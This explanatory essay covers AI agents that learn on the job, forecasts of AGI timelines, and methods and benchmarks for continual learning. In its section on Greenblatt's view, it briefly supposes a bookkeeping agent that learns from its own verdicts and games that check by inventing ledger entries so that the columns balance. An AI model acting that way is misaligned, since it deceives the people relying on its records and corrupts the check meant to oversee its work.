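# AI agents that learn on the job: the profit in replacing labour and the effect on AGI timelines

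## The claim and its terms

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent that learns on the job would work for long stretches without supervision and improve with experience, as an employee does. A newly hired bookkeeper, for example, is slow at first because she does not know which suppliers invoice late, how the owner likes the monthly figures laid out, or which expense codes her predecessor used wrongly. After six months she has learned all this, mostly without anybody having written it down, and is worth much more to the firm. A large language model, the kind of AI behind products such as ChatGPT, may know more about accounting than she ever will. But it normally starts each session with the abilities it had on release, plus any notes someone gives it.

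Some forecasters think firms mostly use AI to help their staff, and seldom to replace them, largely because current models don't learn on the job as employees do. They argue that a developer that solved this problem could sell labour instead of a tool, that the potential profit would attract heavy investment, and that success would bring artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer. AGI here means AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as people. The best-known statement of the claim that current models lack this ability comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025).

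### Weights, context windows and agents

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a number, called a weight, that controls how strongly one unit influences the next. Training adjusts these weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm changes the weights a little whenever the output is wrong. A language model mostly learns to predict the next piece of a text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the same weights for practical use, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring behaviour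 more likely.

After that, the developer normally freezes the weights. One reason is that training a finished network on new material alone tends to overwrite what it could do before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Another is to keep control of the model's behaviour. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that users could easily turn a model racist if every piece of their feedback changed its weights. The same article reports the computer scientist Yejin Choi's worry that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for a model that has gone on learning since. Developers do release new versions, and between versions they often fine-tune a model (train it a little further) or connect it to databases of recent facts. The bookkeeper, by contrast, learns from her own work in one particular firm, and by the next day she can use what she has learned.

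A model with frozen weights can still adapt within a session. Its context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once, including the answer it is producing. *Context windows*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, compares the window to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. By early 2026 several companies offered windows of one to two million tokens, the larger of which holds about 25 novels. If the owner of the firm types at ten o'clock that train tickets belong under a different code, the correction stays in the window and the model can apply it at eleven. This is called in-context learning. It doesn't change the weights, so the correction is lost when the session ends unless some software has saved it. Products that seem to remember a customer from one week to the next generally store notes in a separate database and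 copy the relevant ones back into the window.

Continual learning, which the forecasters say is missing, means improving from experience after release while keeping earlier abilities. People in the field also call it online learning or, more loosely, learning on the job. The definition doesn't specify a method, and researchers disagree about whether a very long context window and good notes could ever be enough or whether the model's weights have to change.

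The other capability is autonomy, and a system that has it is called an agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, perform tasks of many steps with uncertain outcomes along the way, and act on its surroundings, for example by creating files or delegating to other agents, with little or no human oversight. An agent works in a loop. A person supplies a goal, and the model produces a next step, such as opening a spreadsheet or searching an inbox. Ordinary software carries out the step and puts the result into the context window. The model uses that result to produce another step, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or has gone wrong. The software that runs the loop, provides the tools and stores the notes is called the harness, or "scaffolding" in the *International AI Safety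 Report 2026*. Autonomy is usually measured by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would need.

A system can have autonomy or continual learning without the other, though the two are easy to confuse because a good employee has both. An agent might reconcile a year's accounts overnight but repeat a misunderstanding the following year because it retained nothing from the first attempt. Conversely, a chat system could learn its owner's tastes over many months and still only answer questions.

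### Assisting, automating and replacing

AI can change the bookkeeper's work in several ways, and arguments about AI and labour often shift between them. It can assist her by suggesting a code for each invoice, which she then checks. She still does the work, but faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* draws on some studies in which software developers completed certain tasks 20 to 30 per cent faster with AI assistants. AI can also automate a task, so that invoices go into the ledger without her involvement and she spends her day on the rest of her work. Or it can replace the job, so that the firm employs no bookkeeper.

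Replacing a job takes more than automating the tasks in its description. The worker also notices when a supplier's bank details have changed for no good reason, knows whom to ring about it, and decides what to do first on a bad day. If an AI handles nine tasks out of ten, the firm still needs someone for the tenth, and that person may have to understand the other nine.

Labour substitution is AI doing work in place of a paid person, rather than making that person more productive. It can happen before AI can do a whole job. If a firm with five bookkeepers automates invoice entry, it may need only four. Or it may keep all five and have them chase late payments, so knowing that a task has been automated is little help in predicting how many people the firm will employ. What AI is able to replace also differs from what employers have replaced, and most forecasting milestones refer only to ability.

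### Timelines and milestones

A forecaster's timeline is usually a probability distribution over dates. For each date t, it gives the probability P(T ≤ t) that AGI, or some narrower milestone, will have arrived by then, where T is the date of arrival. The median is the date at which this probability reaches 50 per cent, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are the dates at which it reaches 10 and 90 per cent.

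A forecast's median does not show how widely its probabilities are spread. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecast when AI would be able to take over the coding at a leading AI company. Daniel Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead both put a 10 per cent chance on January 2027 or earlier. Their medians were fourteen months apart, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 and January 2050. Eli Lifland's distribution was even more lopsided, with the 10th percentile about two and a half years before the median and the 90th some forty years after it. All three have since brought their forecasts forward, which means moving probability from later dates to earlier ones. The shape of the distribution still matters for any argument about news, because a piece of news can change the near part of the curve while hardly affecting the tail, or the reverse. The forecasts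 also assumed that development would go as fast as is technically feasible, so a government-ordered pause would not have proved them wrong.

Forecast dates for AGI depend on how the milestone is defined. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median answer was 2047 for machines that beat people at any task without help, and 2116 for the complete automation of every occupation. Most readers would think the two descriptions meant nearly the same event. For this reason the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead belong, has mostly stopped using "AGI" as a technical term and uses it only to refer loosely to a set of narrower milestones.

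Some definitions of AGI would also settle the question in advance. The forum post *Real AGI* proposes to reserve the term for systems that combine reasoning and reflection with autonomy and continuous learning. This definition is reasonable and may match what many people have in mind, but it makes it true by definition that adding autonomy and learning brings AGI nearer. Their effect on timelines is an open question only for milestones defined by what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Four such milestones recur in the debate.

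The plainest definition of AGI is AI that can replace 99 per cent of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil used this threshold in *AI Timelines* (2023), a written dialogue between the three forecasters. The restriction to remote work excludes robotics, because people who work entirely from home do their jobs through a computer. Using the jobs of 2023 keeps the target fixed as AI changes what people do for a living. They still disagreed, with median estimates of 4, 13 and 40 years away.

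The other milestones come from the AI Futures Project, and two of them concern AI research because the group expects AI that speeds up this research to determine how fast everything else happens. An Automated Coder can take over all the coding at a company trying to build AGI. By the group's more exact test, the company could remove every human coder, use 5 per cent of its computing power to run the AI, and still progress as fast as it would with human coders and no AI. In the looser wording of August 2026, the leading AI company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Both versions compare AI without engineers to engineers without AI, so a company could reach the milestone while its engineers were still adding something by working alongside the AI.

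A Superhuman AI Researcher must be able to write code and also match the best human researcher in what Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call research taste, which means choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* describes this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. In November 2026, everyone in the group thought this was likely to happen in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

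Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the broadest of the four and the nearest to what most people mean by AGI. It is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. To pass the working test, a system must be able to fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips to run that many copies. Because the test allows three months of preparation, a system that needed special training before taking up a new occupation might still pass, even if it learned nothing afterwards from doing the work.

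### The argument in five premises

With these terms the argument about learning agents can be set out in order, each premise followed by what a doubter denies.

1. Continual learning and autonomy are what current AI lacks as a worker. A doubter thinks that the main shortfall lies elsewhere, in ordinary mistakes of reasoning for example, or that stored notes and long context windows already do most of what learning would do.
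2. Supplying the two capabilities would be very profitable, because customers would pay for AI in place of wages. Against this, one can deny that much would be left over after the costs of computing, supervision and errors, or that competition would let the developers keep it.
3. The prospect of profit will get the capabilities built soon. Sceptics reply that money cannot set the date for solving a research problem that has resisted decades of work.
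4. Once built, the capabilities will speed progress towards AGI. The opposing view is that AI research can be automated without them, or that what an agent learns in one firm's accounts department does little for research anywhere else.
5. News of a breakthrough should therefore bring forecasts of AGI forward. Someone who rejects this holds that good forecasts already allow for such a breakthrough, so that its arrival would move them very little.

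People accept different combinations of these. Patel put more weight than almost anyone on the lack of continual learning and thought solving it would be enormously valuable, but in 2025 he did not expect a solution within the next few years. Kokotajlo replied to Patel that their timelines were not very different, but he gave continual learning less weight. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, he thought it quite plausible that scaled-up versions of existing systems could automate nearly all of AI research without human-like continual learning, which would then follow soon after. Rejecting the argument is therefore not by itself a reason to expect AGI late, since AGI might be reached without first solving learning on the job.

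The claim about news also does not depend on the claims about money. Suppose the profit motive is weak, and a university group with no commercial interest finds a way for models to learn from experience without forgetting. The discovery should change forecasts as much as if a company had made it for profit, provided that such models would speed up the research that leads to AGI and that forecasters had not expected them so early. The claims about money matter for estimating, before anyone has announced a breakthrough, how likely one is in the next few years.

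## What learning on the job involves

The definition of continual learning leaves open where an agent stores what it learns. It can go into the model's weights or into the harness, as notes, saved procedures and records of past work. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test made up of long office assignments, covers both in one formula. Let θ be the weights, s the material kept in the harness and e the latest experience, including any corrections. A step of learning is then

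(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = Uₙ(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where n counts the steps and U is the rule that turns experience into changes. If the weights are frozen, θ stays the same and whatever the agent learns has to go into s.

Such a change can also do harm, so the definition needs a measure of whether the learner got better. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) supplies one. The researchers take a learner through K stages of training, and after each stage they test it on the material of every stage. R(i, j) is its score on stage j once it has trained up to stage i, and R(0, j) is its score before any training. From these scores they calculate two averages:

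backward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ (R(K, k) − R(k, k)), for k = 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = [1/(K − 1)] × Σ (R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k)), for k = 2 to K

Backward transfer is negative if the learner has forgotten earlier material. Forward transfer is positive if earlier stages have prepared it for material it has not trained on yet. Suppose an AI bookkeeper learns invoices, then payroll, then year-end accounts. It scores 80 on invoices straight after learning them but only 60 at the end, while its payroll score stays at 70, so backward transfer is (−20 + 0)/2 = −10. Without any training, it would have scored 40 on payroll and 30 on year-end accounts. Just before it starts training on each of these, it scores 50 on that task, so forward transfer is (10 + 20)/2 = 15.

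For a long time, research on continual learning focused on forgetting. Andrew Lampinen argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning* (2026) that this is now the smaller problem, because large pre-trained models forget much less than the small networks researchers used to study. Lampinen thinks the weak point is cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster because of them, and may understand the old ones better afterwards. Language models have trained on an enormous number of tasks but still don't learn an unfamiliar field as efficiently as that training would suggest.

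### Online learning, in-context learning and retraining

In machine learning, online learning means that a model alternates between making predictions, receiving feedback and updating as experience arrives, in the strictest version after every example. A spam filter that adjusts itself after each email is an online learner even if it has forgotten what last year's spam looked like. An agent that saved up a week of corrections, learned from them all at once and retained them for years would be doing continual learning, but not online learning in the strict sense. Forecasters who write "online learning" usually mean lasting improvement, regardless of when the updates happen.

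In-context learning is fast enough to look like learning on the job. Patel describes writing an essay with a model, passage by passage. Its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad, but they improved after he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it the result. By the end of the session, the model had lost everything it had learned. Lampinen calls the boundary between the context window and the weights artificial. Brains also have several memory systems, but their timescales overlap, and changes in the connections between neurons can last anywhere from milliseconds to a lifetime.

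Periodic retraining has the opposite problem. What the model learns lasts, but the developer does the retraining for everyone at once. The essay *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* imagines Anthropic collecting successful sessions from its coding agent every month and training the next model on them. It accepts that this might produce a very powerful coding agent, but argues that retraining improves a model's general picture of the world, while the model's knowledge of where it stands in its own work exists only in the current context. A bookkeeping agent retrained this way would know more about bookkeeping in general, but might still not know that a particular firm's landlord always invoices twice.

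The definition has to apply to the individual agent that made the mistake, because that is the learner an employer cares about. Successive versions of ChatGPT, taken together, have learned a good deal from users' complaints, but in that case the learner is the whole product line, including its developers.

Patel's case rests partly on developers' heavy use of retraining. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) noted that AI companies train models in skills one at a time, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel, and that a whole industry supplies the practice environments. He argued that this would be pointless if the companies were close to a model that learned as people do. That inference seems too strong, because every copy of a model benefits from a skill the developer trains once. Teaching common skills in advance could therefore make sense even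 for models that learned well at work, just as firms hire accountants who have already studied accounting.

### Hard cases

Patel's main evidence was the more than one hundred hours he had spent building tools to help produce his podcast, for tasks such as tidying automatic transcripts and picking clips to post. These are short, self-contained language tasks that should suit a language model, but he rated the models' work at five out of ten. It bothered him more that he couldn't help them improve. He could rewrite the instructions, but the models did not practise, examine their failures and pick up small improvements as his human staff did. He thought people were useful more because of these habits than because of their raw intelligence.

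To show why instructions fall short, Patel imagined teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries once, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker without any practice, and fails, and the notes get longer. In the formula's terms, s keeps growing while each student arrives with the same untrained θ. Patel thinks no student would ever learn to play. He is surely right about the saxophone, since much of the skill is in the breath and fingers and can't be written down.

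Office work is a less clear case because so much of it is already text. Patel allows that summaries may be enough in software engineering, but he has seen a coding agent undo a hard-won improvement because the summary of the session left out the reason for it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the problem is mostly that people don't give models enough context. He knows of nobody who has put all the relevant background to their job into a form a model can easily read. Everything published on Interconnects would fit into an existing context window, since it comes to only 500,000 tokens by a model's estimate. Lambert had not tried this, so his argument is more a reason to doubt Patel's diagnosis than evidence against it.

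Patel's other example is a video editor who, after six months, has a deep and usable understanding of his preferences, of the channel and of what works for its audience. His editors learned this by noticing many small things for themselves, without anyone designing exercises for each part of the job. This takes more than retaining corrections, because the editor also decides what is worth learning. *Continual Learning Exam* grades this ability in five tiers, the top two of which concern research. On the lowest tier, fixed rules determine what an agent learns from and when. On the second, the agent makes those decisions itself within a familiar family of tasks. On the third, where the video editor belongs, it can do so in an unfamiliar field without anyone designing a new procedure. *Continual Learning Exam* places current products on the lowest tier, with signs of the second, since agents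 can already choose what to save within memory systems that people have designed for them.

Suppose an agent has unlimited, perfectly accurate notes but no new skill. It can look up every invoice it ever coded and every correction it received, so it gets better at anything the notes answer directly. It is less clear whether it has learned to handle a supplier unlike any it has seen before. A bookkeeper with six months' experience would have a good guess, while the agent has only a larger archive. By the definition used here, notes count as continual learning to the extent that they improve later work, including work they don't directly describe, so an archive that only grows does not count.

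Sources disagree about where that line falls in practice. *When Memories Get Good* argues that long context, good summaries and detailed documentation could together function as learning on the job, even if nobody finds a safe way to update weights during that work. Some evidence supports this. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), for instance, an agent with frozen weights used corrections stored in an external memory to solve 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang* takes the opposing view that learning in context probably recombines concepts the model already has, while changing the weights could form new ones.

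Nightly retraining could count as learning on the job. Kokotajlo, commenting on Patel's essay, described a gradual transition in which a company adds a round of fine-tuning every week and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. He called the early form of this janky and unprincipled. It would still count if an agent that made a mistake on Tuesday did better on Wednesday because of it and could still do last month's work. People also seem to consolidate some of what they learn overnight. Retraining would not count if the company pooled the experience of a million customers into one set of weights and details specific to each firm were lost in the averaging, because the agent would improve in general without learning more about its own job.

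Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on AI forecasts, distinguishes two things that people tend to group together as "continual learning". One is an effectively endless context that hardly degrades with length. The other is a solution to the "first day on the job" problem, in which a model never stops being a novice at the things specific to its job. An agent with an endless context could remember every day it had worked and still do the job like a newcomer. Nesov expects that solving the novice problem will need reinforcement learning on the obscure things a particular agent deals with, and that the endless context will come first. Products sold as continual learning might then bring only modest revenue and leave models worse than people at adapting to particular jobs.

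The research group Epoch AI is more hopeful about very long contexts. Its paper *The huge potential implications of long context inference* treats them as a way to tackle continual learning itself, and reports that context lengths have been growing thirtyfold a year while models have become much better at using them. Both views could be right about different jobs. A client manager's main asset may be remembering everything that has passed between her and forty clients, and an endless context would supply most of that. It would help less with piano tuning, which depends on a trained ear.

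### Byrnes's argument about imitation

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a frozen network is limited in what it can learn to do, however long its context. He was disputing the idea that a model trained to imitate people would also pick up their ability to keep learning.

1. Real continual learning is what happens to a person over twenty years in a new career, or to a program such as AlphaZero, which became an expert at board games by playing against itself. In each case a fixed rule makes permanent changes to the weights (or to their counterpart in the brain). The learner acquires new concepts, builds further concepts on those, and works out things that nobody has shown it.
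2. Suppose a developer takes a program that learns Atari games by trial and error and records its moves as it improves from random play to expertise. The developer trains a language-model-style network, a transformer, to predict each next move, and then freezes it. To imitate the learner, and not only the player it had become, the frozen network would have to go on improving after the record ends.
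3. The original program improved by changing its weights over millions of steps. The imitator has to reproduce the effect of those changes using only its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its context.
4. An ideal imitator could do so. If it could search through every possible program, it would eventually find the learner's own algorithm and run that. But training a transformer searches only among the things that a transformer's layers can compute, and it settles on whichever of them comes closest.
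5. The only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm will have become after millions of steps is therefore to run those steps and really change the weights. Anyone who does this is running the learning algorithm itself and has stopped imitating it.

On this view, a language model can closely imitate Joe as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, because its training data include many people at both stages. But it cannot imitate how Joe changes as he learns, at least not well enough to simulate him spending years building a field that is not in the data.

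Byrnes did not conclude that language models are stupid, or that they could never be scaled up to superintelligence. He took no position in the essay on how far released models, as opposed to models that have only been pre-trained, depend on imitation. He also left aside whether placing a language model inside a larger program could produce a system that learns continually.

The most practical reply builds on that last possibility. Ordinary software outside the network could collect an agent's experience, turn it into training data and periodically update the weights. Byrnes accepts that such a system would be a true continual learner by his standards, because the weights themselves would change. He doubts that a closed group of language models could invent useful new concepts this way and train them into themselves, but that is a separate prediction about how well the method would work.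 His argument has little force against people who expect developers to add weight updates, and applies mainly to those who expect longer contexts or better notes to be enough.

Another reply is that companies no longer train models by imitation alone. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever succeeds, and as tasks get longer, success depends more on learning things partway through. Training might therefore produce a network that learns well within its context even though no human text demonstrates how. When a reader raised this, Byrnes conceded that he had moved sloppily between several claims. He does hold the broader claim that no training method can teach a frozen network to be a continual learner of this kind, which he bases on the fifth premise. That premise is an unproven judgement about what is practical, and reinforcement learning gives more reason to doubt it than imitation does.

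The disagreement is sharpest over a thought experiment in which Byrnes imagines a model trained on data with all linear algebra removed, then given the textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. A sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't yet understand matrices, and the model has to make sense of it from scratch, in a fixed number of layers, each time it produces a token. A student in the same position changes as she reads, and after some weeks the sentence makes sense to her.

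One of Byrnes's critics replied that a model can also write. It could work out what a matrix is, explain it in its notes in terms that suit it, and build on that explanation at the next step, so that the number of layers would no longer limit its chain of reasoning. Byrnes answered that such notes would be another textbook that the model must read without the necessary concepts. Nobody has tested this. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time* (2026) suggests that the choice between notes and weights may be less stark than this exchange implies, since it found that reinforcement learning can improve how an agent uses the experience it has kept.

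### A difference of degree or of kind

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave Patel a different answer. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and then adjusting, with the brain doing something like a reinforcement-learning update. The signal can come from a colleague or from looking at the result. Patel had imagined a model writing itself a set of practice problems each time it received feedback, and doubted that this would work across many kinds of task. Greenblatt thought a model could learn from the feedback directly. For the podcast tasks, he thought simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably be enough, but no company offered it as an easy-to-use feature.

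He thought current AI was worse at this than people in two ways, both of them differences of degree. One is that it judges its own work less reliably. Judging reliably is hard because a system that learns from its own verdicts is rewarded for any work it approves, whether or not the work is good. A bookkeeping agent that approves any ledger whose columns add up will learn to make the columns add up, perhaps by inventing an entry.

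The other is sample efficiency, how much a learner gains from each attempt. In June 2026, Patel compared lifetime totals on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. Someone who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The model's total is at least 50,000 times larger, and about a million times larger at 200 trillion. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that part of the difference comes from how people count data. Evolution may also explain some of it, by giving infants a head start. For learning on the job, though, the lifetime total matters less than how many corrections a trained model needs, compared with a trained person, to stop making a particular mistake.

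Greenblatt and Byrnes contradict each other less than they seem to. Greenblatt compared human learning with methods that change a model's weights, while Byrnes denied that a network with frozen weights could do the same thing. There could be a limit to what a model can learn from notes and context, even if weight updates differ from human learning only in how much feedback they need.

Finding out whether the difference between human and agent learning is one of degree or of kind would require observing both over a long period. A test could give a person and an agent the same unfamiliar job and the same feedback, then plot the quality of their work against the number of corrections each received. If the difference is one of degree, the agent's curve rises more slowly but keeps rising, and newer models need fewer corrections to reach a given level. If it is one of kind, the agent's curve levels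 off below the person's, no matter how many more corrections it receives. Running the agent once with notes and frozen weights, and once with weight updates, would show whether one method or both have this limit. The job would also have to depend on concepts missing from the model's training, because otherwise a rising curve might reflect knowledge the model already had. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem with a measure of gain that separates learning from prior ability.

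Byrnes has proposed a smaller test for research on networks that imitate learning programs. Researchers would stop recording the teacher while it is still improving, then see whether the frozen student goes on to discover strategies the teacher had not yet found. He knew of no published result of a student doing so. A reader of his essay reported that a small network trained on 50 steps of a simple gambling problem kept learning up to the hundredth step. That result counts against the most sweeping version of his claim, but the rule the network had to imitate was far simpler than the learning he had in mind.

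Existing benchmarks are closer to real work but less able to settle the question. The best system in *Continual Learning Exam* passed fewer than half of the assignments. However, every system ran with frozen weights, worked through one fixed sequence and had at most one chance to revise each piece of work, so the scores don't show whether ten times as much feedback would have closed the gap. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared keeping notes with updating weights, using a model small enough to retrain with little compute, and found that the better method depended on what was changing. Agents that rewrote their own instructions learned each new subject quickly but then did worse on the next, while some methods that changed the weights built up knowledge steadily but were slow to replace outdated facts.

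## How language models can keep learning after release

The update formula from *Continual Learning Exam* is also useful for sorting the methods, since some change only the stored material s, some only the weights θ, and some both. The stored material and the weights also affect each other. An agent's saved notes can supply examples for its next round of training, and retraining may change how well the model uses those notes.

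### Summaries, memories and skills

The simplest thing to store is a summary. When a long session nears the limit of the context window, the harness has the model write a short account of what has happened, clears the window, and starts again with that account at the top. This process, known as compaction, takes little compute and no training, but the model has to predict what will matter later. *Learning on the Job* cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60 per cent of the facts and silently dropped constraints on the agent's behaviour. An AI bookkeeper could lose the instruction never to pay a new account without ringing the supplier first, and the summary would not show that anything was missing.

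Written memories are notes of lessons, kept outside the conversation, that the agent can search when a similar case comes up. A skill is a written procedure, such as instructions for closing the month's accounts, that the agent loads when needed. Methods of this kind don't change the network's weights, so Byrnes's argument about frozen weights applies to all of them.

*Learning on the Job* is a fairly clean test of written memories. Its agents handled 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with another model playing the customer. At the end of each task, a program checked whether the agent had left the bank's database in the right state. The agents had to look up the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents. Each agent attempted every task four times, going through the whole set once before repeating any.

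One version of the agent kept no memory between conversations, a second was told afterwards only whether it had succeeded, and a third was also shown the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The two learning versions wrote one rule per conversation, in the form "when this happens, do that", and could search their rules later. With Mistral Large, whose weights anyone can download, the agent succeeded in 6.4 per cent of attempts without memory, 10.3 per cent with feedback on success alone and 17.0 per cent with corrections. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

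The 22 newly solved tasks mentioned earlier slightly overstate the method's benefit. The researchers chose those 84 tasks because the agent without memory failed them in all four attempts, so its baseline score was zero by definition. A fairer comparison covers all 97 tasks, of which Mistral Large solved 13 at least once without memory and 32 with corrections, still a large gain.

Stored lessons hardly helped the agents on their first attempt at a task, even late in the first round, when they had lessons from most of the other tasks. Mistral Large with corrections solved 9 tasks on the first attempt, against 6 without memory, a difference that could easily be chance. By the fourth attempt it solved 23. So the agents learned to handle situations they had met before, though the customer might word things differently. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends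 on its own rule, and a real bank does get the same requests repeatedly. But the agents showed little of the learning that lets a bookkeeper handle an unfamiliar supplier better because of the suppliers she already knows. The feedback was also always correct, the researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system.

Waiting until the end of a task to learn from it wastes whatever the agent could have used halfway through. On the other hand, a rule drawn from a single mishap may be wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later*, try to get round this with a method called StepLearn, which lets an agent use a lesson at once but makes the lesson earn its place in permanent memory:

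1. After each action, ordinary software compares the new state of the screen or surroundings with the old one. If something notable has happened, such as an error or several steps without progress, a small second model writes a hypothesis. It states when a policy applies, what the policy is, and what effect to expect.
2. The agent can use the hypothesis from its next step until the end of the current task.
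3. A hidden copy goes on trial. When the agent takes a relevant action in a later task, the software records the predicted effect beforehand and checks it afterwards. The task that gave rise to the hypothesis doesn't count, and each later task counts at most once.
4. The hypothesis enters permanent memory once at least two later tasks have supported it, provided that they make up at least 67 per cent of the tasks with a clear result. The software can still withdraw it if it turns out to be unhelpful.

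The agent cannot see the advice during the trial, so the software learns only whether the predicted effect tends to follow a certain kind of action, not whether following the advice causes success.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 155 web browser tasks and 134 household tasks in a text simulation, with five attempts at each. GPT-5-mini averaged 59.9 per cent on the browser tasks and 84.0 per cent on the household tasks, compared with 46.5 and 21.6 per cent without learning. The best rival memory method reached 55.6 and 71.3 per cent. GPT-5-mini already scored 58.7 and 85.1 per cent on its first attempts, so the four later attempts added almost nothing. With another model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the browser score rose from 54.8 to 61.9 per cent over the five attempts. The evidence is therefore stronger for learning within a task, and perhaps from one task to the next, than for steady improvement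 over a long period of work.

Stored lessons can also make an agent perform worse. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the safeguards that remove unhelpful lessons, GPT-5-mini's household score fell from 81.3 per cent in the fourth round to 67.9 per cent in the fifth. Cheng, Du and colleagues isolated one cause in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (2026). Their agent repaired programs with nine kinds of bug and wrote itself short instructions. One instruction, about errors at the boundaries of a range, had passed its tests on boundary bugs. The agent's average score was 0.713 when it received this instruction for every kind of bug and 0.816 when it received it only for boundary bugs. An agent that never learned anything averaged 0.775. Both of the learning agent's averages were calculated from the same instructions and finished repairs, so the difference between them came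 entirely from where the instruction was applied. However, each task was labelled with its kind of bug, and office tasks seldom have such labels.

### Changing the weights, and why networks forget

Fine-tuning teaches a model by changing its weights. A developer collects examples of the right behaviour, such as invoices with their correct codes, and trains the model on them until it gives the right code without a written reminder. The lesson then takes up no room in the context window. But the model's other abilities depend on the same weights, so changing them can make it worse at other tasks.

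A toy network with two weights shows the effect. Suppose it determines who pays for a train ticket. The input x₁ is 1 for every ticket, and x₂ is 1 if the trip was for a client and 0 otherwise. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where 1 means the firm pays and 0 means the client pays. At the start w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the network charges every ticket to the firm, which is wrong only for client trips.

Now train it on a client trip alone. The output is 1 and should be 0, so the error is 1. Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. With a step size of 0.5, the rule is

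new w = old w − 0.5 × error × x

Both inputs are 1, so both weights fall by 0.5, giving w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = −0.5. The client trip now produces 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, as it should. But an ordinary trip now produces 0.5, halfway between the values for the firm and the client, because both kinds of trip depend on w₁ and the training took account of only the client trip. Catastrophic forgetting is the same effect across billions of weights.

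The toy network could have learned both lessons, since w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 gets every ticket right. Most remedies steer training towards a solution like that. Replay mixes old examples in with the new ones, and if training alternates between ordinary and client trips, the weights settle at 1 and −1. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that matter for earlier work, here w₁, so training mostly changes w₂. Distillation trains the updated network to keep giving the old network's answers. Another remedy is to add new weights for the new lesson. *Continual Learning Exam* dates the discovery of the problem to 1989 and representative work on these remedies in deep networks to 2016 and 2017. It has proved hard to apply them cheaply and repeatedly to a model whose original training data run to trillions of words.

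Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a popular way to fine-tune a model while training far fewer numbers. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, which form an adapter. Their product is added to W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin matrices have a width of 32, together they contain about 1.6 per cent as many numbers as W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, which makes mistakes easy to undo. But while the adapter is in place, it can interfere with old abilities just as ordinary fine-tuning can.

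Kim, an independent researcher, gives an extreme example in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*. Kim taught a small language model 10,000 facts in sequence. After training with fine-tuning or LoRA, the model could recall at most 36.3 per cent of them. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, rose from about 46 to more than 1,000, so it had also lost most of its ability to predict ordinary text. Kim's alternative, an external layer of edits, answered 99.9 per cent of the questions and barely changed the perplexity. I would not apply the failure rate to large models, which forget less, and recalling a fact is also much easier than acquiring a skill.

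Test-time training adjusts some of a model's weights while it is being used. The software turns the current problem into a training exercise, for instance by using a few worked examples supplied with it, and the adjusted model then answers. One version doesn't need to be given correct answers. The model attempts a question many times, the software treats the most common answer as correct, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to it. This works when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer, but otherwise it reinforces the error. Many test-time training methods restore the old weights afterwards, so they count as continual learning only if somebody keeps the useful changes.

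Zhao and colleagues compared this majority-vote method with StepLearn on the locally run Qwen model. The majority-vote method raised success on the browser tasks from 25.0 to 37.9 per cent and on the household tasks from 66.4 to 73.5 per cent. StepLearn reached 57.8 and 88.1 per cent without changing the weights. StepLearn's own designers ran the comparison, and a better training recipe might narrow the gap, but the results do not support the view that notes are just a stopgap until weight updates arrive.

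### Google's sleep framework

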